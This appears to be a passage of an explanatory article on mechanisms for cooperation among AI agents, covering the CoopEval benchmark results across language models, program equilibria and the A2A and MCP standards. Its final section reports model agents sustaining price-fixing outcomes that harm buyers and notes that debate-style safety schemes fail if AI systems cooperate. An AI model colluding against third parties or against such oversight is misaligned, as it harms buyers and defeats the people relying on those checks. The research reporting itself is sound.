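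To apply the rule, an agent needs to know more than its partner's past actions. Suppose X defects against a partner in good standing, and Y later defects against X as punishment. When Z meets Y, it sees that Y's last action was to defect. Z should cooperate, because Y was only punishing X, but it can't know this without X's record. To interpret X's record, Z also needs the records of X's partners, and so on. An agent with a shorter record may treat agents that enforce the convention as if they had broken it.

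Reputation also depends on lasting identities, since an agent that can return under a new name escapes its record. Tewolde and colleagues add that even a few uncooperative agents may spoil interactions for everyone, because other agents have to judge correctly who was at fault in every dispute.

### Mediation

With mediation, agents can let a third party, the mediator, act for them. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the one that delegates if only one does. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the agent's behalf, so delegating is as good as defecting. For an agent, delegating is therefore never worse than acting for itself, and sometimes better. But both agents defecting is still an equilibrium, because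 an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

The mediator needs the power to act for the agents, and they must trust it to follow its plan. Unlike a contract, it doesn't need to move payoffs between them.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Why defecting stops paying | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Observable actions, enforceable payments | The defector owes more than it gains | The agents can't agree on terms, or have nothing to pay with |
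| Repetition | The same partners, no known last round, enough concern for the future | The partner defects later | Mistakes trigger lasting punishment, or the agents renegotiate it |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and reliable records | Later partners defect | Agents misjudge who was at fault |
| Mediation | A trusted third party that can act for the agents | The mediator defects for the partner | Too few agents delegate |

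### CoopEval: one theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an outcome that every agent strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also needs complete records that include partners' partners.

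The proof uses grim trigger, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. When agents choose a mediator or contract, each proposes the right one, votes only for it, and plays the original equilibrium if the group chooses anything else.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it usually remains an equilibrium for everyone to always defect, refuse to delegate and reject the contract. In the two-format game, both companies prefer sharing either format, A or B, to the wasteful mixed equilibrium. The theorem therefore applies to both formats and gives no reason to choose one over the other.

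### CoopEval: the experiment

Tewolde and colleagues tested what agents do in practice using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, counting Gemini with and without reasoning as two models. None of these is among the strongest systems of late 2026. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

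The main scores come from four games, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Another is a Traveler's Dilemma like the one described earlier, but with two sellers who set prices between $2 and $5. In the public goods game, three agents decide whether to contribute to a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with a second agent, who decides whether to share the returns. A fifth game, a stag hunt, served as a check.

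With repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. With mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group chose one by approval voting. Tewolde and colleagues did not show agents all the proposals at the final stage, because the agents would then have needed to coordinate on one of several similar options.

The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what agents get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

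| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
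| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often. Contracts had the best average score, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game, and repetition did better than either in the trust game.

The agents also divided the gains unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.450. Claude scored 0.557, and in the public goods game it averaged less than agents get when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

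In the stag hunt, the order of the mechanisms was almost reversed. Agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation, where a successful joint hunt scores 5. The better outcome in a stag hunt is already an equilibrium, so agents need reassurance about their partners more than a penalty for defecting. Using contracts to provide that reassurance may add complexity for little benefit.

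### Why reputation did badly

The theorem requires fuller records, but agents did slightly worse with them. Under reputation, agents also did better when they saw fewer past rounds or when another round was less likely, although a lower chance of another round should make cooperation harder to sustain. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. When the partner had defected, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time.

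Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier for agents to understand than others. A contract spells out the new incentives, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. But an agent with a list of past actions must work out what they mean, and has no way to agree with the others on how to interpret them. The agents therefore lacked a convention about what counts as bad behaviour, and more data did not give them one.

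Mediation and contracts avoided this difficulty because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The models' proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative in 94% of cases in the public goods game, but in the trust game most models' contracts did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

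### Selection among models

Users may switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that scored above average. They didn't simulate it for reputation, because its random rematching doesn't give a score for each pair of models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
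|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes the models that sometimes cooperate, because others exploit them. Adding a mechanism causes selection to remove the models that defect or use the mechanism badly instead. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen had the second-highest score in the mixed population but the second-lowest after selection, once it had fewer agents to exploit.

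The result is encouraging because repetition produces almost full cooperation without a contract or mediator. But the simulation only changes how common six fixed models are and doesn't train new ones, so it can't show whether a developer could build an agent that exploits the models that survive.

Tewolde stresses that the scores come from only one or two versions of each mechanism. Contracts and mediation may have succeeded because of the voting procedure, and reputation might do better with a built-in rule for labelling agents good or bad. Each combination was run three times, which is too few to judge individual pairings, so the evidence comes from the averages.

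### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents can also read each other's source code before acting, which people cannot do. In a program game, each principal submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. The programs could also be prompts that a language model interprets. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no principal gains by changing only its own program.

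The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma is "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both principals submit it, each gets 2. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first principal gets at most 1. The agents need no repeated play or outside enforcement, but both principals must submit identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one principal writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the programs defect against each other.

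A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. This can work even though each program's action depends on a proof about the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The 2016 paper extends this to programs with limited time to search. However, it may not be possible to prove much about a large neural network.

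Another approach requires only that a program can run its partner's program. The program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates without simulating anything, so all the others cooperate too. With ε = 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average. Against this program, one that always defects gets 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.02, while one that cooperates gets 2.

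*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the simulating program also cooperates with the proof-based ones in the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and their programs would still cooperate, which few procedures for coordinating with strangers allow.

When three agents use simulating programs and each program simulates the other two, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step and the process may never end. Simulating only one partner, chosen at random, avoids this, but the program then can't always determine which partner to punish, because a partner that defects may itself be punishing another program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence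 of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, and it gives the simulated programs a shortened sequence so that the process must end. They also show that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

### Why many equilibria return

Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games in 2004, so letting agents read each other's code makes many more outcomes stable but doesn't determine which one they reach. Suppose the first company in the two-format game submits the program "use A if the other program is identical, and otherwise hold the partner to its minimum payoff", and the second submits the same program with B in place of A. Each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself. When the two meet, both carry out their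 threats and the agents end up in the wasteful mixed equilibrium, even though each has read and understood the other's code.

Programs could also contain a clause for renegotiating bad outcomes, as in safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows that principals have no reason to leave out such a clause if other programs don't punish them for including it, though they still have to choose which clause to include.

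Agents also may not learn the good equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to lead both agents to defect, in repeated games and in program games.

Agents that can't read each other's code may still know that they are similar. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice it does has an argument for cooperating, but decision theorists disagree about whether the argument is sound, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the partner to cooperate. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperate more when researchers tell them that their partner is similar. But the models cooperated about as much when the similarity score was arbitrary as when it came from relevant tests, and they overestimated how similar they were to others. Someone who controls the score could therefore persuade an agent to cooperate with a partner that will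 exploit it.

### What communication standards settle

Companies already use common standards to connect agents. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects independent agents with each other (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Google released A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations support it. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, whose *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the foundation as a neutral home for such projects.

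Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the standard defines four kinds of object:

- An agent card is a file at a fixed web location that describes what an agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected".
- A message carries text, data or files.
- An artifact is what the task produces.

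A2A also has a coordination protocol for choosing how to communicate. The card lists the available connection types and versions in order of preference, and the other agent uses the first one it supports. If it supports none, the connection fails with a named error. A request without a version number always means version 0.3, which avoids the misunderstanding that could arise if two agents each promised to use "the current version".

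Using this procedure to choose between A and B would favour whichever of the two data-exchanging companies published the card. That matters less for A2A's own connection types, because the standard requires them to work equally well.

An early specification of A2A lists negotiation as a goal, but this means choosing between text, files and structured data. The four objects don't include payoffs, penalties or a rule for dividing gains. When a task is marked "rejected", the other agent learns that the work won't happen, but not whether the refusal broke an agreement or what should follow. Developers have to supply the contracts, records and punishments themselves.

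The standards' designs also affect which mechanisms developers can add. A2A assumes that agents can't see each other's tools, memory, model or plans, so it gives them no basis for a program equilibrium. In the July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), each request carries its own version, identity and capabilities, and the protocol no longer keeps a session linking requests. An application can still link them by passing an identifier back and forth. But if an agent is to reward or punish a partner for past behaviour, its developer has to build the record of that behaviour.

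### When the convention is a cartel

In CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers cooperate by both charging $5 instead of undercutting each other down to $2. The benchmark gives this outcome a score of 1, but the payoffs leave out the effect on buyers, who would call it price fixing. After selection among models, the sellers' average payoff was $5, the most they could get by cooperating, under each of repetition, mediation and contracts.

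These mechanisms sustain cartels as well as useful conventions, because they remove the gain from leaving. Forgiveness helps a cartel survive an accidental price cut, and a renegotiation-proof punishment stops its members from excusing a deliberate one. Forbidding contracts between sellers would not be enough to prevent collusion, because repeated interaction can sustain it without an explicit agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that collusion between pricing algorithms is already a concern. They add that some proposals for AI safety rely on AI systems competing with each other, for example by debating in front of a human judge, and that these proposals would fail if the systems cooperated instead.

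Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and Tewolde proposes that evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it. He describes ongoing work on whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against third parties, whether stronger agents use it to exploit weaker ones, and how well it works with deceptive agents and under different communication protocols. He also proposes a "mechanism card", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would state what a mechanism requires, what theory guarantees, which version the researchers tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they saw.

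These tests are planned but have not been run. The CoopEval scores can't replace them, because those scores count only the players' payoffs. In the pricing game, a test for collusion would also have to count the buyers' losses, so that a mechanism that kept both sellers at $5 would no longer get a perfect score.
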